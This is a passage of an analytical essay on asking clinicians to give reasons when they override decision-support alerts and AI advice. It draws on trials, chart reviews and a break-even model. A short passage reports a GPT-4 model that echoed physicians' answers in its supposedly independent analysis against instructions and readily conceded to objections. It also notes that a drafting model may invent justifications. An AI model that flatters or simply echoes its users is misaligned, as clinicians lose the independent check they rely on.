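The alert's effect of more than 40 percentage points is not directly comparable to the seven points for antibiotics. The Philadelphia team counted what happened after each alert, when the prescriber had already chosen the drug. The antibiotic researchers counted prescriptions across all visits for a cold, including the many in which the physician had never considered an antibiotic. An alert can stop more than half of the orders it appears on and still lower the overall prescribing rate by only a few points.

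The comparison group was also unusual because pharmacists phoned its prescribers. The trial therefore compared a near-block on the screen with a person's advice. An ordinary alert that the physician could dismiss might have given a different figure as the comparison.

The alert accepted only one reason on screen, *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. According to Roshanov and colleagues, the prescriber then had to certify in a second window that the diagnosis was still active. The physician whose patient has a mechanical valve and *Pneumocystis* pneumonia would have got past the alert with a few clicks. If her patient had instead had another infection for which this was the only suitable antibiotic, she could not have given that reason on the screen.

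The trial's main result measured compliance, not how many of the abandoned orders had been wrong. Many probably were, since another antibiotic is often available. In the earlier equation, this means the trial measured *w* + *c*. The four delays show that *c* was not zero, because at least some abandoned or postponed orders had been right.

Roshanov and colleagues call the delays inappropriate, so the decisions were wrong even though no harm was recorded. A delay in treating *Pneumocystis* pneumonia or protecting a mechanical valve could easily have ended worse. Weighing the delays against the alert's benefit would require knowing how many bleeds it prevented, which can't be determined from a count of orders.

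The Philadelphia alert was probably dangerous because it offered a narrow choice of reasons and required a phone call for everything else. A system that records any reason would have let each prescriber type one and continue at once, so the four delays should not be attributed to asking for reasons in general. But the results do not show why the four prescribers held back. Some may have found that their reason was not listed. Others may have had an acceptable reason but given up on seeing a message that the combination was "completely prohibited", and such a physician could give up just as easily at an empty box.

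## What clinicians write and what the reasons are used for

Trials count the orders that physicians abandon, while the reasons physicians give for going ahead are a separate kind of evidence. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers all 560 justifications that 50 clinicians typed into the three rule-based alerts piloted in Chicago in 2019. Clinicians typed something for 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the alerts on risky prescribing for older patients and 21% of the alerts on unneeded tests. For the rest, they let the record state that they had given no justification. The rates may differ because a missing justification looks worse for an opioid than for a urine test.

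The researchers read a random 100 entries to draw up categories. Two of them then coded all the entries separately and settled their differences by discussion. Most entries fell under three themes:

| Theme | Typical entries |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis or symptom | "anxiety", "acute pain" |
| Context for the decision | A short course, a long-standing medication, failed alternatives, or some version of "benefits outweigh risk" |
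| A conversation with the patient | From a detailed account of risks and plans down to "discussed" |

Three physicians on the team then scored each entry from 1 (clearly appropriate) to 9 (clearly inappropriate), with 4 to 6 meaning uncertain. They had to discuss 70% of the entries to agree on a category, and they classified 65% as uncertain. They rated entries about tests more favorably than entries about opioids.

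The raters saw only the entry, not the patient's chart, so their ratings don't show that two-thirds of the decisions were doubtful. A careful prescriber and a careless one might both type "anxiety". The entries were also very short. If the physician in the warfarin case typed "*Pneumocystis* pneumonia, warfarin reduced, daily clotting tests", her entry would be more than twice the average length.

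A short note can follow a good deal of thought. Horsky and colleagues, who had clinicians think aloud through 171 prescribing decisions, found that "sometimes brief but often complex reasoning" came before they declined an alert's suggestion. After low-severity alerts, clinicians usually left the prescription unchanged once they felt confident that the patient would tolerate the drugs and that the benefit outweighed the risk. They might well record that reasoning as "benefits outweigh risk". But they were talking to researchers, which may have made them reason more than they would at the end of a long clinic. A clinician who has weighed nothing can also write those three words, so a reviewer needs the chart to tell the two cases apart.

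### Checking overrides against the chart

Several teams have assessed whether clinicians' overrides of rule-based medication alerts were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so it may not represent their colleagues. The inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to some combinations of drugs. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found about 60% of overrides appropriate at a 793-bed teaching hospital. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides from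 six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017 and judged 81.6% appropriate.

The averages hide large differences between types of alert. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, 98% of overrides were appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a substitute because of poor kidney function. In the Boston intensive care units, by contrast, most overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate. The hospital had recently replaced its own software with a commercial system, and half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which had not triggered kidney alerts in the old system. The share of appropriate overrides therefore reflects the quality of the alerts at least as much as the clinicians' judgement.

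The Boston team also looked for injuries caused by the drugs. Reviewers who did not know how the pharmacists had rated each override found 56 possible or definite injuries among the 1,636 cases in which the patient received the drug. The rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 after appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. An earlier study by Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, had suggested the same association, but it found only seven adverse drug events in a sample of more than 47,000 overrides.

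There are reasons to distrust the exact size of the sixfold figure:

- Only four of the 56 injuries were definite.
- Thirty-six were a prolonged QT interval, an abnormality on the heart tracing that can precede dangerous rhythms but often does not.
- The pharmacists' criteria took account of the patient's QT interval before the drug. A patient whose interval was already long could therefore be more likely both to have an override rated inappropriate and to cross the threshold for an injury afterwards.
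- The confidence interval, 4.63 to 7.71, is narrower than 56 events would normally allow.

Still, the direction is plausible, and it supports respondent 2's concern in Ghent that some overrides are unsafe.

The two rates and the total also imply that roughly 43 of the 56 injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists had considered appropriate, which were much more common than inappropriate ones. A reason requirement that stopped every inappropriate override and no others would therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of the injuries. The other injured patients got a risky drug for an acceptable reason, and closer monitoring after the order might have helped them.

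Chart reviews that look only at overrides also miss alerts that physicians wrongly accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is unusual in examining both. Reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. Physicians had overridden 200 of the 382. Even if all 28 relevant alerts were among the 182 that physicians did not override, the other 154 were irrelevant. The researchers deliberately picked 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the proportion of irrelevant alerts is probably lower elsewhere.

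### False, empty and habitual reasons

A reason can be wrong even when the override is right, and the reverse. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) tested one stated reason against the chart, in the intensive care units of a large US teaching hospital. Clinicians there could override a rule-based alert without explanation or pick from up to six preset reasons, one of which was "Inaccurate warning". They chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions:

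| Type of alert | Overrides called "Inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 |
| Dose | 30 | 21 |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

The reason was usually reliable for allergy warnings, since most of these patients had already taken the drug without trouble, but it was not reliable for interaction warnings. All 15 interaction warnings were accurate by the reviewers' standard, which counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm, however rare. The study suggests that the clinicians may have called these warnings inaccurate because intensive care patients are monitored so closely. If so, their reasoning was defensible but they chose the wrong preset reason, and the system did not let them add a comment to it.

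They were at least choosing deliberately. Only 22 of 493 clinicians used the label, and the one who used it most did so for 39% of their overrides. Other records look more like habit. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at the two Saudi hospitals often gave no reason, and that 68% of the entries they did type were meaningless characters. Anyone in a hurry will type such characters if the field accepts them. Requiring an entry every time could easily produce more of them, and the log would then look complete without containing any more information.

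"Will monitor" is harder to judge, because it is a reasonable answer that takes one click. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians had to give a reason only when overriding allergy alerts. They gave one for 27.9% of the interaction alerts they overrode, and about two-thirds of those reasons were "Will monitor". It was also the most common reason given for ordering a drug that matched an allergy on the patient's list.

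Physicians responded in much the same way to an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports 742 overrides, and in 650 of them the physician chose to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These plans may be sensible, especially if the blood pressure reading was a fluke, but the entry looks the same whether or not the physician carries them out.

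The Boston researchers propose linking the reason for an override to the action it describes. If a physician overrode a warning about digoxin and amiodarone, two heart drugs, and picked "Will monitor", the system would prepare an order for a blood test of the patient's digoxin level. For our physician, entering "daily clotting tests" as the reason would order those tests. Besides saving typing, this would address the injuries that follow appropriate overrides, which a better-written reason cannot prevent.

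### Who reads the entry

Clinicians often write override reasons as though somebody will read them. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found reasons that deferred to another party, although other users often cannot see override reasons. Free-text comments on the kidney disease alert also passed responsibility to another physician. This can be dangerous, because a general practitioner who enters "cardiology to decide" may believe she has handed the question over when the cardiologist never learns about it.

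An accountable justification at least goes into the patient's record, but colleagues may never read it. Pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital reviewed only about 1% of flagged prescriptions, and reviewing takes paid staff time. When an entry is very short, the reviewer also has to check the chart, which takes longer than reading the reason.

*A Qualitative Description* raises the possibility of using the entries to measure individual clinicians' performance, since some persistently give strong reasons and others give weak ones or none. This would ensure that the entries are read, but three physicians cannot tell from 65% of them whether the decision was sound, so a score based on them would mostly measure how well people write notes. Clinicians would soon learn which phrases score well. Those who expect an entry to serve as evidence in court may already write defensively, which makes them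 less likely to admit that they were unsure.

Even a correct and useful reason may not lead anyone to fix the record. Clinicians were right to override 40 of the 48 allergy alerts they called inaccurate, but staff corrected only one of the underlying allergy entries during the patient's stay in intensive care. One patient's record listed a severe reaction to seafood as an allergy to iodine, which set off a warning about amiodarone because that drug contains iodine. The next physician to order a drug with iodine in it would get the same warning. The hospital's earlier software handled this better. When a physician gave the reason that the patient did not have the allergy, the software immediately offered to delete the allergy entry.

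### Finding broken alerts

The best-documented use of stated reasons is to repair the alerts. It began by accident at Partners HealthCare in Boston, when a student researcher reading override comments noticed how angry some were. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then examined the comments systematically in *Cranky comments*. Of the 282 rules that had shown an alert between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had received at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules, looked up the patients' records, and checked whether the rule had worked as its designers intended.

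Sixty-two of the 120 rules were broken, meaning they had fired at least once contrary to their stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but ignored an important fact in the chart. The two groups together made up 27% of all the rules in use, and the true figure could be higher because the method misses faulty rules that nobody complained about. However, a rule that misfired once counts as broken just like one that misfired every day.

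The comments often identified the fault. One rule warned that a patient taking digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians objected that the test had been done and the result was normal. The rule fired whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, because its list of beta blockers left out carvedilol. One physician responded, "you are stupid". The comment contains no clinical reasoning, and a reviewer grading the physician would mark it down, but it correctly signaled that the alert was faulty.

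Aaron and colleagues had 36,369 comments and wanted to know which rules to review first. They ranked the rules by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested irritation, and 16 of the top 20 proved faulty or improvable. A statistical text classifier, trained on comments that a person had labelled, found 17 such rules in its top 20. Picking 20 rules at random would have found about 12, so neither method was dramatically better than chance at the top of the list. The classifier also took far more work than the word list. Ranking rules by how often people commented on them did worse than chance. The organisation settled for a daily email of all the comments, with those that suggested irritation highlighted.

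Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe the practice at a larger scale. Teams at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville reviewed comments on rule-based alerts every working day, excluding medication warnings and predictive models. Clinicians there left 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. One clinician wrote that a heart surgery patient had "already received beta blocker". Carvedilol was missing from the list again, and adding it cut the number of alerts by 97%.

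Both organisations also added smiling, neutral and frowning faces to their alerts that opened a feedback box. Clinicians used the faces far less than the comment field, but their messages went straight to the team. When a warning meant for patients on one class of antidepressant began appearing for every adult, complaints sent through the faces let the team correct it within four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The team also replied to people who left feedback, so clinicians could learn what had happened to their complaints. The physicians in Ghent had missed this kind of response when dealing with machines.

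Rubins and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 messages, half of them override comments and half sent through the faces. About 22% gave a clinical exception, which is what a reason requirement is meant to elicit. Another 19% said that the alert should not have fired, and 14% that it had reached the wrong person. Many of the messages were therefore about the software rather than the patient, though these percentages cover both kinds of message, not just override comments.

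Comments were optional at both sites, and clinicians left them on fewer than 2% of alerts. The comments may have been informative because people wrote only when they had something to say. Requiring comments could make the useful ones harder to find. Mass General Brigham received several hundred override comments a day, few enough for a small team to read, but it had more than 12,000 interruptive alerts a day. If clinicians had overridden half of those and had to explain each time, the team would have received over 6,000 comments a day, many of them just "ok" or "will monitor". Optional comments that someone reads are probably more useful for finding broken alerts than required comments that are too numerous to read.

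### Training a model on overrides

A person can fix a rule that leaves out carvedilol with one correction. A machine-learned system could in principle adjust itself to the overrides, and Singh and colleagues proposed a way to do this in April 2026. Their company's design is for clinics that manage chronic disease, and no test of it has been published yet.

They sort overrides into five kinds, each calling for a different response:

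| Why the clinician overrode | What the system should learn |
|---|---|
| She knew something that was not in the record | The record needs that information |
| She had the same facts and disagreed | The recommendation may be wrong |
| She agreed but had no time or staff | Nothing about the recommendation |
| A local protocol ruled it out | The protocol |
| She lacked the skill or confidence to do it | She needs support |

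The last kind is the most dangerous to misread. Suppose the system recommends starting a drug for heart failure, and 35 of 50 clinicians decline because they have never started anyone on it. A model that counts every override equally would conclude that the drug is a bad idea and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to give each clinician's choices a weight that rises with her estimated capability *κ*, which runs from 0 to 1:

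weight = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*

In a simple weighted vote, the 15 clinicians who accept the drug would outvote the other 35 if each of their votes counted more than about 2.3 times (35 ÷ 15) as much as each of the others'.

This approach depends on knowing which clinicians are capable. The system estimates capability partly from how well its current model of good treatment predicts a clinician's behaviour. A physician who keeps rejecting bad advice could therefore look incompetent, and the system would give less weight to her objections even though they were correct. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would check the finished model against patient outcomes. They also acknowledge that such comparisons can mislead, since patients whose doctors override the advice may have been sicker to begin with.

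Bad overrides could also do lasting damage, because once the model stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, and no new data can reveal the error. The clinicians whose overrides the system gives the most weight may also share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify. Singh and colleagues let the value of a treatment depend on the clinic's payment contract as well as on the patient. Funer and Wiesing would not accept a financial incentive as a reason for overriding advice, and it is hard to see why it should be a better reason for giving advice.

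The proposal makes little use of stated reasons. It infers the kind of override from patterns of behaviour, on the grounds that clinicians do not label their overrides. A reason requirement could supply some of those labels. A physician will readily type that the patient has stopped taking his tablets or that clinic policy forbids the drug, but is much less likely to type "I don't know how to start this drug", particularly if colleagues can read it. Making reasons visible is supposed to encourage careful decisions, but it would also discourage this admission, which would be the most useful to the system.

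### Sorting and drafting reasons with language models

Large language models could reduce the work of reading clinicians' comments. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using one to summarise users' comments on alerts so that the alerts can be improved. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* tried ChatGPT on 778 comments from a Stanford Hospital pilot of an AI-driven alert for deteriorating patients. Those comments recorded why the patient was deteriorating and what the staff did about it, so the study tested sorting clinical shorthand rather than reasons for overriding.

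Sorting happens after the decision, so it doesn't remove the physician's pause. It is limited by how little information the entries contain. If three physicians could not judge most of the Chicago entries, a model reading the same five words can only be uncertain too, or guess. Sorting could be more useful for grouping thousands of complaints about one alert, where no single entry needs to contain much information.

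A model with access to the chart could instead write the reason, offering our physician a finished sentence about *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the reduced warfarin dose and the planned clotting tests. She would save time, and the next clinician would get a fuller note than "PCP pneumonia". This is an improvement for a physician who has already thought the case through.

If a physician has not worked out why she is overruling the AI, letting it draft her justification defeats most of the purpose of requiring one. She no longer has to search for a reason, so she is less likely to notice that she lacks one, and approving a draft takes about as much effort as closing the alert. She would still be answerable for the words, but they would tell her colleagues little about her thinking, since she could have approved the same fluent paragraph with or without careful thought. The draft is also AI advice.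 People in the meal experiment often followed the simulated AI when it was wrong, and a tired physician could approve an invented justification just as easily.

If the chart already contains a good reason for the override, the software could have used it to keep the alert from appearing. Otherwise, a model drafting the physician's reason has to make up something plausible, and it would do so most often in the cases where the physician's own account matters most. A system later trained on these reasons would be learning partly from its own output.

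A hospital could reverse the order so that the physician still has to find the reason herself. She would type a few words first, and the model would then prompt her for anything missing, such as which test she plans and when, or add details from the chart for her to check.

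## When the system's advice is wrong

When clinicians must give a reason only for overrides, rejecting bad advice takes the same extra effort as rejecting good advice, because the software cannot identify which of its recommendations are wrong. The requirement can prevent wrong overrides, but it can also lead clinicians to accept wrong advice. Which effect is larger depends heavily on how often the advice is correct.

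### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose a system makes *N* recommendations, and a share *a* of them is correct for the patient. Clinicians override correct advice at rate *c* and incorrect advice at rate *w*. (These are rates, whereas in the discussion of trials the same letters stood for numbers of prevented overrides.) Adding the wrong overrides to the wrong acceptances gives

unsafe decisions = *N*[*a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)]

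A requirement that discourages overriding will probably lower both rates. If it lowers *c* by *x* and *w* by *y*, it prevents *N*·*a*·*x* wrong overrides and adds *N*(1 − *a*)·*y* wrong acceptances. It therefore reduces unsafe decisions only if

*a*·*x* > (1 − *a*)·*y*

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations. Before the hospital requires reasons, clinicians override 20% of the correct advice and 70% of the incorrect advice. Afterwards they override 12% and 55%. The table shows what happens at two levels of accuracy:

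| Share of advice that is correct | Wrong overrides | Wrong acceptances | Unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180, falling to 108 | 30, rising to 45 | 210, falling to 153 |
| 60% | 120, falling to 72 | 120, rising to 180 | 240, rising to 252 |

The same change in behaviour prevents 57 unsafe decisions when the system is 90% accurate but adds 12 when it is 60% accurate. Total overrides fall in both cases, from 250 to 163 and from 400 to 292 respectively. The requirement breaks even when accuracy, *a*, equals *y* ÷ (*x* + *y*), which is about 65% here.

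These invented figures favour the requirement, because in them clinicians give up 40% of their wrong overrides but only about 21% of their correct ones. If clinicians dropped overrides at random, the break-even accuracy would be *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*), or 78%. By this formula, the better clinicians are at catching the system's mistakes, the more accurate the system has to be before the requirement helps. If the requirement removed only wrong overrides, *y* would be zero and it would help at any accuracy.

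Most rule-based drug alerts fall far below either break-even point. If 30% of alerts are relevant, the requirement must lower the override rate for relevant alerts by more than 2.3 percentage points for each point it lowers the rate for irrelevant ones. If advice is right 90% of the time, the requirement must lower the override rate for correct advice by only about a ninth of a point for each point it lowers the rate for incorrect advice.

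For simplicity, the model treats every recommendation as right or wrong, and every response as full acceptance or full rejection. It assumes that a physician who rejects bad advice then does something safe, although she could replace the system's mistake with one of her own. It also assumes that override rates are the same for all patients and don't depend on *a*, although physicians may check a system less once they have found it reliable. It leaves out the time it takes to give reasons and anything the hospital gains by using them to repair the system.

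Counting all mistakes equally is another simplification, but an easy one to relax. Let *r* be the harm of an average wrong acceptance divided by the harm of an average wrong override. The requirement then reduces total harm if

*a*·*x* > *r*·(1 − *a*)·*y*

If wrong acceptances are three times as harmful as wrong overrides, the break-even accuracy in the example rises from 65% to 85%. If the reverse is true, it falls to 38%. When a system warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ignoring a correct warning could kill the patient, while following a false one may lead only to blood tests and an unneeded antibiotic, so *r* is probably well below one. For a system that recommends which patients to send home, *r* is probably above one, since a needless night in hospital does less harm than sending home someone who is seriously ill.

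### How clinicians respond to unsafe advice

This approach depends on how well clinicians can tell good advice from bad. In one experiment, 38 physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive care unit, where a mannequin, a chart and a monitor represented each patient. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous by setting extreme doses. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

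In the model's terms, *w* was 0.83, *c* was 0.29 and *a* was two-thirds. Across the 228 decisions, that works out to about 63 correct overrides, 44 wrong overrides and 13 wrong acceptances. If having to give a reason had made the physicians drop overrides at random, they would have lost more correct overrides than wrong ones. The excess of wrong overrides over wrong acceptances therefore doesn't by itself show that a reason requirement would help.

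These figures are only a rough guide to practice. A recommendation can be safe without being the best one, so stopping a safe recommendation was not always a mistake. An extreme dose is also easier to spot than a plausible error, and the physicians had no other patients waiting. The 19 physicians whose eye movements the researchers could track glanced at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not look significantly more at its explanations or at the patient's data. Physicians wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves, in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice.

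Physicians also seemed resistant to wrong advice in a study of skin disease that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs with help from an image-recognition model that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar pictures, or an explanation written by a large language model. With the AI's help, the share of cases in which the physician's first diagnosis was right rose by 21.5 percentage points, and the AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong.

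This result is weak evidence that physicians reject bad advice. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who was wrong both before and after seeing a wrong prediction would get the same accuracy score whether she adopted the AI's error or kept her own. The result does show why the model should not count every override of bad advice as a safe decision, since physicians who are right so rarely on their own will often reject the AI's wrong diagnosis in favor of another wrong one.

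In a parallel experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether a skin mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. On their own they got 69.7% right, a higher starting accuracy than the physicians had on their task. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by 21.1 points when a language model had explained it. The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task also relied on the AI more than the physicians did. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) presents this as evidence that deference to AI depends on the user and the task, rather than being an inevitable result of seeing its advice.

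DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a language model's explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians who saw these explanations were better at judging when they were right. That could matter more for overrides than for diagnosis, because a physician who knows when to doubt herself can limit her objections to cases where they are sound.

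### Advice that clinicians reject

Measuring how often clinicians reject correct machine-learned advice is harder, because for many treatments nobody knows which choice was correct. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from real sepsis records. The advice came from a model that had learned from past patients which doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs seemed to improve survival. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

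The clinicians chose the recommended treatment 42% of the time when they saw the advice and 33% of the time when they didn't, so the advice changed few decisions. Seven of the 24 never let it influence them. The clinicians often rejected the advice, but without a known right answer, we can't tell how often they were wrong to do so. Other researchers have criticised the model for departing from what clinicians understand to be good care.

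The study's findings on acceptance are more useful. Twelve of the clinicians accepted some parts of a recommendation and left others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One agreed with a small dose of a blood-pressure drug but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours. If a rule requiring reasons counts every departure from the advice as an override, she has to justify a sensible compromise, and she could avoid doing so by giving both treatments at once.

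Physicians may also give in more readily to advice to treat than to advice against treating. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues described a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to 420 US primary care physicians. The physicians said whether they would prescribe or refer, saw an AI's recommendation, and decided again. Of those who had first decided against treatment, 67% changed their minds when the AI recommended it, whereas only 22% of those who had chosen treatment changed theirs when the AI recommended against it. The AI's advice doesn't explain all of the switching to treatment, because 18% of the physicians who had decided against treatment switched to it even when the AI agreed with their first decision.

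The vignettes did not test whether the advice was correct, but the results suggest that a single override rate for all advice is too crude. These physicians resisted advice to hold back and tended to follow advice to act. Requiring them to explain a refusal to treat would add pressure to follow the advice they already accepted most easily, while requiring them to explain treating against advice would counter their usual tendency. A hospital could reasonably require a reason only when physicians treat against advice.

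### Sepsis warnings that ask for a response

Hospitals already use machine-learned systems that record how staff respond. One is COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis from a patient's record and warns the nurse. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its first five months in two emergency departments in San Diego. The nurse answers each warning by choosing from a list that includes "Will Notify MD Immediately", "Sepsis Treatment/Workup in Progress" and "No Infection Suspected". Nurses chose to notify the physician in more than half of cases and closed about 5.9% of the warnings without an answer.

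Unlike a reason requirement, this arrangement has the nurse answer whether or not she acts on the warning, so ignoring it is no more work than following it. The answers stayed consistent over the five months, with no sign that nurses had started clicking whatever came first. But each nurse saw an average of only 1.65 warnings a month, far fewer than the drug alerts a busy physician may see in a day.

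After the hospitals introduced COMPOSER, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with a predicted 11.4% without it. Boussina and colleagues compared the periods before and after, but they didn't randomise or test a version of the warning that lacked the list, so the results can't show whether asking for an answer contributed. They also didn't examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Any wrong acceptances, such as giving antibiotics to people who didn't need them, would be among those patients, so the study leaves out that half of the model's sum.

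The recorded answers helped identify possible wrong overrides. Among patients who had sepsis, the expected wait for antibiotics was nearly seven hours longer when the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected" than when the nurse chose to notify the physician. The nurses may have caused some of that delay by dismissing correct warnings, but patients with few signs of infection would probably have waited longer anyway. A hospital could use such entries to decide which cases to review.

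TREWS, a machine-learned sepsis warning developed at Johns Hopkins, provides a real value to compare with the model's *a*. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts at five hospitals, 89% of which were evaluated on the system's page. Of the evaluated alerts, 38% were confirmed as sepsis. If the alert is taken to mean "this patient has sepsis", its accuracy is well below the 65% break-even point. A requirement with the same effects as in the invented example would then add about 63 unsafe decisions per 1,000 alerts. It could still reduce total harm if missing a case of sepsis were more than about three times as bad as acting on a false alarm.

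If the alert means only "examine this patient for sepsis", however, it may often be good advice even when the patient doesn't have sepsis. A physician who examines the patient and finds nothing has followed the advice and shouldn't have to justify herself. So before a hospital requires reasons for overriding a prediction, it has to decide what action the prediction is meant to prompt.

Clinicians also sometimes dismiss a warning without disagreeing with it. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023 from another widely used sepsis model, made by the records company Epic. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* gives clinicians' reasons for dismissing Epic's alert. Some disagreed with it, but others were busy with urgent care, were not on the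 patient's main team, or were already testing for sepsis. Only dismissals based on disagreement count as overrides here. A form that treated the others as overrides would collect many explanations that don't help assess the quality of the prediction.

None of these studies compares a machine-learned system that requires reasons with the same system without the requirement, so they give no values for *x* and *y*. The trials of rule-based alerts can't supply them either, because they mostly measured compliance. A simulation like the one with the 38 intensive care physicians could provide these values if researchers randomised physicians either to override freely or to give a reason, included advice that an independent panel had judged wrong, and counted both kinds of mistake in each group.

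### Recording the clinician's judgement first

A system could have the physician commit to her own diagnosis or plan before it shows any advice, instead of asking for a reason afterwards. Zewe suggests this might work better than giving users more detailed explanations in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article on the skin-disease study. In that study, some participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw the prediction from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first".

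The preprint's evidence for this is mixed. Seeing the AI first increased the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points when a language model explained the prediction, but the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Xu and colleagues counted physicians as deferential if they got none of the cases right in which the AI was wrong, a measure that captures lack of skill as well as deference. Each physician saw only about two or three such cases. If those cases were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI completely would still have had roughly a 70–80% chance of getting them all wrong.

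In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues report contrary evidence from a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4, a large language model. The researchers instructed the model to set out where its analysis agreed with the physician's and where it differed. Physicians who gave their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect what happens to a patient.

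The formula helps to explain this. On its own, the AI scored 87–90%, well above the physicians' 75%. When advice is that good, making physicians less likely to override it can prevent more mistakes than it causes, even if they also follow more of its errors. Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial can't show how many of its errors physicians followed in either group. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians who had answered first did worse on the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and better in 52.

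Recording a judgement first can also bias the AI's advice. In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first, although the researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake gives her no reason to reconsider it, so the software should withhold her entry from the model until the model has produced its own analysis.

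Language models can be too ready to agree, which complicates the conversation that some of the Ghent physicians wanted. One physician in the trial objected that the AI had wrongly said a patient had a fever, and the AI thanked the physician and withdrew the claim. That override was correct and came with a reason, but a physician with a bad objection might persuade the AI just as easily.

Even if recording a judgement first did not improve accuracy, it would produce a better record than a reason box, because the hospital could see when a physician abandoned a correct plan for wrong advice. Physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case in the trial, though this difference could be due to chance. For drug alerts, recording a judgement first would achieve little, because the physician has already chosen a drug when the alert appears.

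### Asking for reasons on acceptance

A hospital could also ask physicians to explain why they accepted advice. Accepting would then no longer be easier than overriding, so physicians would probably be less likely to forgo correct overrides. This requirement would also more closely resemble the laboratory experiments in which accountability helped.

The obvious objection to requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides is the number of entries. In the invented example with 90% accuracy, physicians would write 1,000 reasons per 1,000 recommendations instead of 163. Many would probably be some version of "agree" or a sentence copied from the AI's explanation. A question asking for one finding from the patient that supports the decision would be harder to answer without thinking, but it would take longer.

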